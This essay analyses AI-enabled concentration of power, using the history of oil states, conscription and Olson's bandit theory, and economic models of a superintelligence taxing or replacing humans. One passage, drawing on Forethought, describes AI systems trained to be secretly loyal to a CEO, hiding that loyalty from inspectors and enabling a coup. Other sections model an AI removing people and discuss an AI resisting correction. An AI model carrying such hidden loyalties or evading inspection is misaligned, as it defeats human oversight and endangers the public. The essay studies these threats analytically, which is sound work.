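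On balance, the evidence suggests that oil has had a real effect since about 1980, mostly by helping dictators stay in power, but the effect is not strong enough to make oil a reliable guide to any particular country. The history of the oil companies suggests that it will matter who collects the profits from AI. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies already shift their profits to places with low taxes, and that the leading AI developers are based in a few countries. A state with no AI companies of its own might lose its tax revenue from wages and gain nothing from AI, which would leave it poor and without an oil ruler's freedom to ignore taxpayers.

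Norway is the best example of a country that was democratic before it found oil and stayed democratic. Its oil fund held over $1.7 trillion by the time of *The Intelligence Curse*, more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. However, Norway is weaker evidence than it seems that democracy can survive when a government doesn't need its people, because Norway's government has always needed its citizens. Most of its public revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians work and pay high taxes.

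### Why the Gulf monarchies pay for citizens they hardly need

The Gulf states come closer to that position. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil, and write that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income economies. A country with a high average income can still have many poor people, and Saudi Arabia certainly has some, but mass destitution is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on health. Most Venezuelans have been poor in recent years, but they became poor as the country's oil income collapsed.

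Drago and Laine open with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals but where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example has a related problem, because the minerals are untapped and so bring no government any revenue, and the country has been through long wars.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, because their rulers had similar incomes and similarly little need for taxpayers but treated their people very differently. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and stayed above the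 average for sub-Saharan Africa.

The figures come from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*. They argue that rulers buy off the population with welfare when they fear a movement that wants to overthrow the whole system, and otherwise keep the money. They base the argument on Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and then test it worldwide. For countries that faced such threats, they construct a comparison from similar countries that did not, and look at how welfare developed in each.

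Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can set it off. They also find that direct payments to people work best. A frightened ruler therefore has some reason to share a large part of the wealth.

Drago and Laine have three objections to taking comfort from this. First, the incentive to neglect people remains even where a threat outweighs it. Second, a ruler who has made concessions to end unrest can go back to repression. Third, AI would let a state spot nearly every plot, while cheap armed drones might make an uprising hopeless. The second objection looks weak, since Omanis kept their hospitals for decades after the rebellion ended in 1976. The third is much stronger, because if rulers provide for people out of fear, they lose that reason once technology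 removes the fear.

Fear may not be the whole explanation, though. The Gulf monarchies have built their claim to rule on looking after their citizens, who now regard subsidies and government jobs as their due. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021), published when several of these governments were trying to cut such spending, reports a survey in which Qataris had to choose between benefits and ranked them clearly and consistently. Citizens like these are no threat to an army, but a ruler who cuts the benefits they value most breaks a promise to people he lives among.

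The treatment of foreigners is harder to explain by need in either of these ways. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they do most of the work outside government offices. Under the kafala sponsorship system, workers' right to stay has traditionally depended on their employers, although several states have loosened the rules. These workers cannot vote and can seldom strike safely, and the state can deport them. They do not live better than the citizens, which suggests that being useful does not earn people good treatment.

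Gulf employers need migrant labourers, but each labourer has little bargaining power because millions of people in South Asia would take the job. A citizen's labour may be worth little to the ruler, but the ruler cannot easily deport or replace him. This is evidence against a simple version of the intelligence curse, in which people do well while they are productive and badly afterwards, and it supports a version based on bargaining power. It also suggests that AI could hurt people long before it made them useless, since a worker whom a machine could replace next month is already in much the same position as the migrant labourer.

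### Mass armies and the vote

Armies provide a second test, because states have already stopped needing most of their soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds that armies grew enormously in the nineteenth century because railways could move and supply them. It finds little sign of a jump at the French Revolution, whose citizen soldiers historians often credit with starting the mass army. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less attractive. On this evidence, the mass army depended on a particular stage of technology and lasted little more than a century.

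Their study does not deal with voting rights, but Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found that conscription made governments more likely to extend the vote to men in wartime. Together, the two studies suggest that railways helped ordinary men win the vote by making them worth drafting.

Drago and Laine tell a similar story about the ancient world, drawing on work by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and as it came into use, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. The evidence from so long ago is thin, but the reasoning is simple. If a weapon works best when many people carry it, rulers have a reason to seek those people's support. Autonomous drones could instead favour whoever owns the factory that makes them.

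Even a dictator had to make concessions to the people he conscripted. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) shows that Napoleon's officials faced widespread draft evasion, which varied with the geography of each part of France. The regime demanded fewer men from regions where the draft was harder to enforce. People who could hide in the hills won this concession without a vote or a parliament. Someone with an army of drones would not need to make such concessions, because drones don't evade the draft.

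If rights depended directly on military need, however, they should have shrunk when mass armies did. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended theirs, but none of them took the vote away from the men they no longer called up. That counts against any theory in which rights vanish as soon as their original reason is gone. People had come to think of the vote as theirs, and political parties did not want to lose their supporters' votes.

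But these governments had lost only one of their reasons to listen to their citizens. They still needed workers, taxpayers, and volunteers for smaller armies. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when all these needs disappear together. The end of conscription shows that rights can last fifty years after governments lose one reason to respect them, which is longer than many people expect the transition to advanced AI to take.

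### Why neglect has not become removal

Oil rulers have always needed people to drill the wells, load the tankers and guard the palace, and foreign buyers who want the oil. Oil also runs out or loses its value, so a far-sighted ruler keeps other options open. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 programme aims to build up other businesses, and the country has tried to reform its treatment of women while doing so. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove most of these limits, because it does not run out, it keeps improving, and together with robots it could eventually do the drilling and the guarding.

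If so, the comparison with oil states understates the danger, because their rulers didn't need taxpayers but still needed guards. It may overstate the danger in other respects. Most oil states were poor and undemocratic when the money arrived, and oil doesn't help its owner cure diseases or grow food. A ruler with very capable AI could provide for people far more cheaply than any sultan could, but he would still have to want to do it.

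Even the worst oil states have mostly neglected their people rather than removed them. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the oil money and left most of the population in poverty. But it had no particular reason to get rid of them, since oil platforms take up almost no room, and the population has grown several times over since he took power in 1979. Neglecting people saves money and removing them takes effort, so a ruler has reason to remove them only if they occupy something he wants or he is afraid of them.

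Whether people would be in the way of AI's owners depends partly on how much the owners build. Solar farms yield very roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so supplying the 20 terawatts humanity now uses would take about 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the world's land. The owners could fit that into deserts. An economy using ten times as much power would need about 13% of the land, and one using fifty times as much would need two-thirds. By then the panels would be competing with farms and towns for space, unless the owners had moved to nuclear power or off the planet. Landowners have evicted tenants for much smaller gains, when sheep brought in more money than rent. The oil states are no guide to that situation, because their rulers never wanted the land people lived on for anything else.

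## The case that a superintelligence would tax people like a king

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an indifferent superintelligence might keep people alive and working, as lords kept their serfs. He grants Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that the AI would want ever more resources and be too strong for any government to resist, but he thinks it would probably get more by taxing people than by taking everything they have. If he is right, superintelligence could produce new kings and serfs. His reasoning builds on Mancur Olson's theory of how bandits turn into governments.

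### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxing people heavily and keeping much of the money for themselves. Most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently still preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he defeated. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) asks why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

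A roving bandit takes everything he can, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce little that can be stolen, so the bandits end up poor too. If one bandit drives off the others and stays, he does better by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He also gains by forbidding murder, because each death leaves him with one fewer taxpayer, and by providing public goods that raise his subjects' income. Olson calls this stake in their output an encompassing interest. He compares the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

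Olson's ruler still governs for his own benefit, as a rancher keeps cattle for his. He raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. If he then collects a third of national income, he gets a third of whatever a new road adds to it. He therefore stops building roads once another dollar of spending would add less than three dollars to national income, even though his subjects would benefit from many more.

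This argument depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A king who thinks only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. Olson remarks that subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king".

Fieldwork in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo supports this part of the theory. In 2009 the Congolese army drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing. The army was too weak to make the villages safe, and the rebels hid in the surrounding forest and raided the people they used to tax. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) found that the raids continued for four to five years and raised kidnappings in the targeted villages by 24 percentage points a year. Revenge does not seem to explain the raids, because the rebels avoided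 villages with soldiers and used informants to locate wealth. One villager said that armed men who do not control a place for long prefer to pillage, because "there is nothing for them to save".

Secure rulers do not always behave as Olson predicts. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the theory assumes rulers maximise profit, which Stalin and Mao did not. Famines under both men killed millions of peasants who could have gone on paying taxes. A superintelligence might fit the theory better than they did. Thompson argues that avoiding waste helps with almost any goal, so an AI would look for the least wasteful way to achieve its own. But such an AI would also stop taxing people as soon as it found a less wasteful way to achieve its goal.

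### From sanctions to payment in advance

In Thompson's running example, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or take it. Thompson first assumes that people are in a fairly strong position, then weakens their position step by step.

At first, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it if people would carry out the punishment. They will do so only if punishing the AI harms them less than the theft does, so they might tolerate small thefts, much as shops tolerate some shoplifting.

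In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. People can move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything this year will find less to take later, so it may do better to take only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The threat of leaving restrains the AI only if some rival would take less. Thompson expects this partly because a rival might have little demand for zinc. But such a rival would also have little reason to let people in.

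If the AI has no rivals, or they collude, people have nowhere else to go. Olson's theory applies most directly here, because the AI controls everything people will ever produce. Thompson expects it to leave them enough to make work worthwhile. It might even limit its own powers, by fixing the tax rate or guaranteeing due process, so that people felt safe enough to produce more. Some familiar institutions would then survive because they increased what the AI could collect. He accepts that this could amount to slavery, but thinks a patient AI would still give its slaves food, health care and education if that raised their output in the long run.

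Olson was more doubtful about such promises. Nobody can hold an absolute ruler to his word, and Olson knew of no long line of such rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property. Part of the trouble was that kings die and their heirs fight over the throne, which makes it hard to plan far ahead. An AI that did not age would avoid that problem, though people would still have no court to appeal to.

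Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same people. They can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and it will do so if

β ≥ I / E

Here E is what the trade is worth to the AI, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is how much it values getting something later relative to getting it now. If E is 40 and I is 30, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.75.

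The model comes from a real trade in late nineteenth-century west central Africa, described in *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007). Caravans of armed middlemen visited villages that had few or no guns. They could have robbed the villagers and sometimes did. But much of what they wanted was ivory, rubber and beeswax, which the villagers left in the forest until somebody had paid for them. The caravans gave the villagers cloth, alcohol and tobacco on credit and often waited months or years for delivery. A caravan that was owed rubber also had a reason to keep other caravans from killing the people who would collect it.

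Credit worked poorly against raiders who wanted slaves, because it relied on leaving goods uncollected in the forest, and villagers could not withhold themselves in the same way. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves mattered more to the trade. Thompson's last case is therefore less reassuring. People can refuse to mine zinc, but they cannot withhold their land or the matter they are made of if an AI wants it.

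### When taxing pays better than stealing

Thompson's central result is about an AI without rivals. Let S be what the AI gets in the first period if it takes everything, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, once people have little reason to produce. Let T be what it collects each period if it taxes people instead. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values today one unit that it will receive next period. A patient AI has a δ close to 1.

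Taxing for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

and stealing is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ)

The AI prefers to tax if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the drop in what it can steal next period, discounted to today.

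Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Stealing brings in 60 more than taxing now but then reduces the amount available to steal by 90, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If each period is a year, an AI could value $67 today as much as $100 next year and still choose to tax. Most businesses are far more patient than that.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He thinks a short-sighted AI is unlikely because a digital mind can make backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. He also warns that deliberately making AIs short-sighted could backfire.

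But a long-lived AI would not necessarily be patient. An AI with a 40% chance of losing its territory to a rival within the year would value next year's taxes at no more than 0.6 of this year's, and on these numbers it would steal. An AI whose own economy doubled every year would also steal. It could turn 100 units of stolen goods into 200 by next year, so a unit of next year's tax would be worth only half a unit to it today. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it to bring both fierce competition and very fast growth, at least for a time.

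### Whether people produce anything the AI wants

The AI in this model can get zinc by taxing people, robbing them or trading with them, but it cannot replace them with a cheaper source, such as machines. The model therefore assumes that human output is worth having. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote on comparative advantage, the economists' reason for trading even with a partner who is worse at everything. He writes that an AI might be better than people at producing zinc, but its computing power could be worth more on interstellar engineering or nanomachines, so it would leave zinc production to people.

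Olson's own theory addresses people whose work barely covers their upkeep. He notes that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him. Slavery and kings both became common once farming created a surplus.

Armed groups in eastern Congo did something similar within a few years. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used the mineral coltan, and speculation pushed coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, followed armed groups in 650 places in the region. As coltan became more valuable, they settled at the mines, protected them and set up customs posts. They could tax coltan there because it is bulky and hard to hide. Miners can easily conceal gold, so when its price rose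 later, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings, and sold work permits and taxed trade.

These groups governed where it was profitable, as Olson would expect, but stopped when they found a better source of income. During the coltan boom, groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had run in villages near the mines, because taxing the mineral was easier. The groups still needed miners to dig it up, but the episode suggests that a ruler can quickly lose interest in the people he taxes when he finds a simpler source of income.

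Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He argues that it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them while pursuing other goals, and that they could bribe it to be more careful. A bribe works only if people have something that the AI wants and cannot take. The bribe would also have to be worth more to the AI than the land and energy it gave up by leaving them alone.

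### Letting the AI replace people

It is easy to add machines to the model. Suppose the AI can seize everything people have in the first period, clear them off their land and resources, and install machines there at a one-off cost K. In every later period the machines yield R after their running costs. Removal is then worth

S − K + δR / (1 − δ)

and it beats taxing when

δ > (K + T − S) / (K + R − S)

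If K is 200, R is 60 and the earlier numbers stay the same, the machines cost twice as much as everything the AI could steal in the first period, and they yield 50% more than the tax. Removal is then worth more than taxing when δ exceeds 140/160, or 0.875. The table gives the total value of each choice to AIs with different degrees of patience.

| Discount factor δ | Tax people | Steal from people | Replace people |
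|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 440 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 1,040 |

An impatient AI still steals. One whose patience, δ, is between 0.67 and 0.875 taxes people, and a more patient one gets rid of them. In Thompson's version, patience protected people because the AI had nothing better to wait for than their taxes. Once the AI can invest in machines, greater patience makes it more willing to accept a large loss now for a higher income later. The long lifespan that Thompson finds reassuring would then make the AI more likely to get rid of people.

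If the machines yield more than the tax, a patient enough AI will replace people, however high the cost. Even if K were 2,000 instead of 200, replacing people would still be the best choice for any δ above 0.99. If the machines yield no more than the tax, the AI has no reason to spend 200 on replacing people, however patient it is. If K fell to 100, there would be no range of δ in which taxing is best. An AI with a δ below 0.67 would steal, and one with a δ above that would replace people.

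The important comparison is therefore between R and T. On the manor, the lord could keep nine sacks a year with the machine but only four with the family, because the family had to eat.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the machines need the land and resources that people are using. An AI with plenty of empty desert could build there first and keep taxing people. The extension also leaves out human resistance, which would make displacing people harder, and any fondness the AI has for people, which would make it more willing to keep them.

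### While the AI still depends on people

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has proposed a milestone for roughly when replacement becomes possible. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with mines, factories, chip plants and robots, can keep growing in number without human labour. They would carry on even if a plague killed everybody. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026), she thought this plausible within five to ten years.

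Until then, an AI that destroyed humanity would also destroy itself. It would need people to run its power stations, and it would need new chips. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the specialised chips AI uses last about five to seven years, and that making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few key firms at each step. Such an AI has a strong encompassing interest in human output, so Thompson's argument works well in this case.

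A superintelligence would not necessarily have an interest in everybody. It would need engineers and miners, and the farmers, doctors and teachers who feed, treat and train them and their successors, but it could do without a great many other people.

This protection would also weaken as machines became cheaper. With the numbers above, an AI with a δ of 0.8 would have no reason to replace people until the cost fell from 200 to 140. Until then it would tax them in a fairly orderly way, and they might reasonably conclude that it would always do so. Meanwhile, it could be spending their taxes on research to make the machines cheaper.

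People would have the most bargaining power during this period, because an AI cannot steal chips that nobody has made yet. They could demand payment in advance, as the African villagers did, if enough of them held out together. Leeson notes that the villagers usually took payment in goods they soon used up, such as tobacco and alcohol, so the caravans could not come back and seize them. People bargaining with an AI would need something similarly hard to take back. A cure for a disease would work for those already cured, but a grant of land or political rights would last only as long as the AI had a reason to honour it.

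## The case for a lasting human ruling class, and how it could be replaced

The king in Thompson's model is a machine, but most people who fear a return of kings imagine a human who uses an obedient superintelligence to stay in power. The case for expecting him to last depends only on nobody being able to remove him, not on whether he has any use for subjects.

### Why nobody could remove him

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that the project's head decides to seize power. The president can order the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence can defeat the army. Congress can pass a law requiring DARPA to give up control, but DARPA can ignore it. Liberal democracy relies on a balance in which no single bad actor can do too much damage.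 The essay argues that a superintelligence, whether built by a democracy or a dictatorship, would by default end that balance and in effect create a global dictatorship, even if it worked exactly as intended.

One commenter replied that DARPA would probably hand the system to the government, and pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, didn't take over the country. But Oppenheimer could not have used a bomb without aircrews and officers, any of whom might have refused. And if the government took charge of a superintelligence, somebody in the government would command it. Another commenter doubted that there would be only one superintelligence. That is a better objection, because several systems of similar strength with different owners could keep one another in check, although power would then be divided among only a handful of owners.

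*AI-enabled coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, examines more closely how a ruler could replace people who might refuse his orders with AI systems loyal to him alone. He would not have to automate the whole army first, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening.

The loyalty might also be secret. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company has replaced his engineers with AI that obeys him. He tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Years later the army buys robots that run on one of these systems. The company's AI is better at hiding the loyalty than the army's inspectors are at finding it, so the robots pass every test and later surround the seat of government.

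Once in power, such a ruler could replace even his closest allies. This matters because dictators who are overthrown usually fall to their own officers and ministers, and only occasionally to a popular uprising. Olson's kings also died and left their heirs to fight over the throne. Forethought suggests a coup leader could rule indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue his goals. Once he died and could no longer explain his wishes, though, the systems carrying them out would be the real rulers.

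Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He expects one to five companies to lead because of the advantages of huge data centres, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. About ten distinct AIs would then decide almost everything. If engineers learned to control those AIs' values precisely, he thinks the chief executives would choose the values, so between one and a hundred people might shape the world.

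All of this assumes that one group gets far ahead and that its AI obeys orders. *By Strong Default* accepts that slow progress might prevent a dictatorship if many people controlled AI at every stage and no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. It also considers a superintelligence that refuses any order to violate people's liberties, but such an AI would have to resist attempts to change it, so its makers could not correct their mistakes.

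Forethought's proposals are more modest. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, armies would buy it from several suppliers, and nobody would command enough robots to take over alone. A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but they would stop the many people who would take an easy chance to seize power and would never go to great lengths to create one.

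### What he would want people for

A ruler this secure could neglect most people, as Drago and Laine expect. But he would still be human, and humans want some things that come from other people.

Company and personal service would occupy few people. Louis XIV's palace at Versailles held perhaps 10,000 courtiers and servants, or about one in 2,000 of the French. A court that size would hold one in 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. The ruler might prefer human cooks and musicians to robots, much as some people prefer handmade furniture, but he would need only a limited number of them. Those at court might do very well. The ruler could not replace a daughter or an old friend with a machine, and royal favourites have often used a king's affection to win jobs for their relatives and mercy for strangers. Something like court politics could therefore survive without a peasantry to pay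 for it.

A wish for status could involve far more people. A ruler who enjoys being above others may want a great many people below him. He would then have a reason to keep them alive and poorer than himself, which would be easy if he owned nearly everything. If he also enjoyed being served, he might make them do pointless work and forbid them to leave, and they would look a lot like serfs. But they could not bargain by refusing to work, as serfs sometimes could, because he would lose only the pleasure of watching them, while a lord depended on his serfs for food.

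Rulers today want loyalty mainly because disloyal officers can overthrow them. A ruler with robot guards would want it only for the pleasure of being adored, and an AI might flatter him better than people could. Cruelty is a more disturbing motive for keeping human subjects, because it requires victims, and robot guards would never take pity on them. Few people are that cruel, but if only a handful of people hold power and nobody can stop them, a single cruel ruler would be enough for this to happen. His victims would be more like prisoners than serfs, since he would not live off their work.

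People under a kind ruler might be rich, healthy and free to do as they liked from day to day, but they would depend on his staying kind and could not choose his successor.

### Who would belong to the upper class

The fear of a permanent underclass has spread widely online. In the usual version, AI will soon do all office work, those who already own enough will stay rich, and nobody else will be able to join them through talent or effort. Many people conclude that they should make as much money as they can now, perhaps by joining an AI company and earning shares in it.

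In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti argues that the shares will not save them. He assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people and more cheaply, and traces the resulting loss of three groups of people.

In his scenario, workers are replaced first. By 2036 or earlier, companies consist of a few human executives overseeing a vast number of AIs and robots. Some people still have jobs, such as doctors whose main function is to take the blame when the AI makes a mistake. The state taxes the automated economy and pays welfare, which the unemployed spend in AI-run shops. They aren't starving, but they have no power and almost no way to rise in society.

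Shareholders follow. The old aristocracy at least supplied officers for the army, but these owners supply nothing, since AI manages their companies and the state can give it orders directly. In peacetime that may not matter. In a war for survival the state wants their factories and planes, the owners sue, and the state arrests them and takes the shares. The AI running an arms company notices that generals and members of Congress now sit on its board, and goes back to building missiles. Olson's reason for a ruler to respect property would no longer apply, because an obedient AI would work just as hard for a new owner. (Whether a state would in fact stop honouring shares and titles is a large question in itself.)

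Borretti says the crux is whether the rich already control the state, and he thinks they have much less political power than people suppose. He also assumes that no government would let a company own autonomous weapons. Forethought's scenarios cast some doubt on that, since in one of them a chief executive secretly redirects a robot workforce to make drones. But if a chief executive did seize the state, ordinary shareholders would be no safer, because an engineer with a few million dollars in stock would still have no army, and the new ruler would need him no more than the old one did.

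Officials are the last people to be replaced. They need sleep, have a fraction of the AIs' knowledge, and think more slowly. If an enemy attacked at night, an AI could organise the counter-attack before anyone had woken the president. Borretti concludes that states that take humans out of decisions will beat those that keep them in, as an army with radios beats one that sends messengers on bicycles. Eventually, leaders choose from options drawn up by an AI that can reliably predict which one they will pick.

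Democracies have often outcompeted autocracies, but Borretti argues that this doesn't show that states in which humans and AIs share decisions would outcompete states that AI runs from the top. He says the record comes from contests among humans, who are all roughly equally clever, and he expects a democracy of apes to lose to a human dictatorship.

### The Roman senators

Some critics of the underclass idea compare today's rich to the senators of the Roman Empire. They say the senators made free farmers dependent on them, left the fighting to others, and then lost their position to the soldiers who had protected them. In this analogy, AI would displace the rich as the soldiers displaced the senators.

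Much of the history is right. Senators had commanded Rome's legions for centuries, but from about the 260s emperors gave those commands to career soldiers. By the mid-fifth century, generals of barbarian descent were choosing the Western emperors. In 476 one such commander, Odoacer, deposed the last emperor in Italy and ruled as king.

But the soldiers served the emperors, never the senators. The emperors also made the laws that tied tenant farmers to the land, largely to protect tax revenue. In 332 Constantine allowed landowners to chain tenants who were planning to run away. By then senators had held no military commands for some seventy years, so they did not first subdue the poor and then lose the army. They also stayed rich long afterwards, and some of the largest senatorial fortunes on record date from around 400. The Senate at Rome faded away only after the eastern emperor Justinian's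 long war for Italy in the sixth century, and in Gaul many of the old families carried on as bishops.

An upper class without soldiers therefore kept much of its wealth for over two centuries, which makes Rome poor evidence that the rich will fall quickly. They kept it partly because the military rulers still needed them. Odoacer and his successor Theodoric could not easily have governed Italy without Romans who knew its laws and taxes, and the senator Cassiodorus wrote Theodoric's official letters. AI could do that work as well, so today's rich might not keep their wealth as long.

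The comparison also fails because Roman soldiers wanted land and offices for themselves, and took them, whereas a truly obedient AI would want neither. An AI would displace the rich only if someone else commanded it, or if it was less obedient than its owners believed.

### Whether competition would force a ruler to hand over decisions

Borretti's last stage relies on rivalry between states, and others have made the same argument about other institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist reducing human involvement to eventually lose their positions to those who don't. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own views in the company's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He imagines a business whose AI does everything better than people can, even people assisted by AI. Its managers and owners would have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI.

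The argument holds as long as there are rivals who can catch up. Suppose a state is four times as strong as its rival, but it keeps humans in its decisions and so takes seven months to double its strength. The rival leaves everything to AI, doubles every six months, and catches up after seven years. A small delay loses even a large lead if the race lasts long enough, so the leading state has to hand over decisions too, reach an agreement, or use those seven years to disarm its rival.

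If it disarms the rival, the pressure disappears. A world dictator of the kind that *By Strong Default* describes could take a week over every decision without a faster rival overtaking him. The two pessimistic arguments therefore weaken each other. The more completely one ruler wins, the less reason he has to hand decisions to his machines, so competition would not bring about Borretti's last stage.

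Even a ruler with rivals would not have to hand over every decision to the AI. The delay comes mostly from approving each action, so he could let the AI act without approval while still choosing its goals. He could tell it years in advance to defend the border and never attack first. Governments already give generals standing orders for the same reason. But no order covers every case. The AI would decide what counted as an attack, and a ruler who learned about the world only from its reports would find it hard to tell whether it had decided well.

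How much this matters depends on whether the AI stays obedient. The later Merovingian kings of the Franks left government to their chief officials, and in 751 one of them took the crown. Japan's emperors also lost most of their power to regents and military rulers, for most of a thousand years, but their dynasty still reigns. Once a ruler stops making decisions, what happens to him depends on what the new decision-makers want, and an obedient AI would give him his power back when he asked for it.

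Borretti doubts that any superintelligence would stay obedient. He thinks it would see its duty to humans as an injury to be fixed, much as a person with a severe compulsion sees the compulsion. This is the weakest part of his essay, because it assumes that the AI, like that person, would want other things that the compulsion gets in the way of. Engineers may well fail to make a superintelligence obedient, but that would be because training is unreliable, not because great intelligence by itself makes service tiresome. He is more convincing when he adds that people who depend entirely on machines could not resist them if something did go wrong.

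### The dispute of November 2026

A ruler with no rivals might still hand decisions to AI because he thought it would decide better, and a democracy might do the same. In November 2026 the leaders of the main American AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should do this.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted a slide from several years earlier, made public in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Mills, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others reasoned that once AI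 is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters of this view compare it with giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions for millennia, and that people should not give up self-determination for them even if the promise is true. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI" (NDTV Profit, *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*). He also accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios stood by its story.

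Amodei's rivals had already objected to giving AI control of society, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei answered that some chief executives repeat such phrases while building the same products as everyone else.

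Amodei, Altman and Wang all publicly reject government by AI, and their companies all sell systems that can do more and more without a human. Ball thinks much of the industry privately expects a handover. He told an audience at Harvard that people hold this view because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it would be good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a benevolent AI to rule, but saw no other option after superintelligence and preferred it to everybody dying. Anecdotes and anonymous sources cannot establish how common this view is, but they suggest that some of the people building AI would not resist a handover much.

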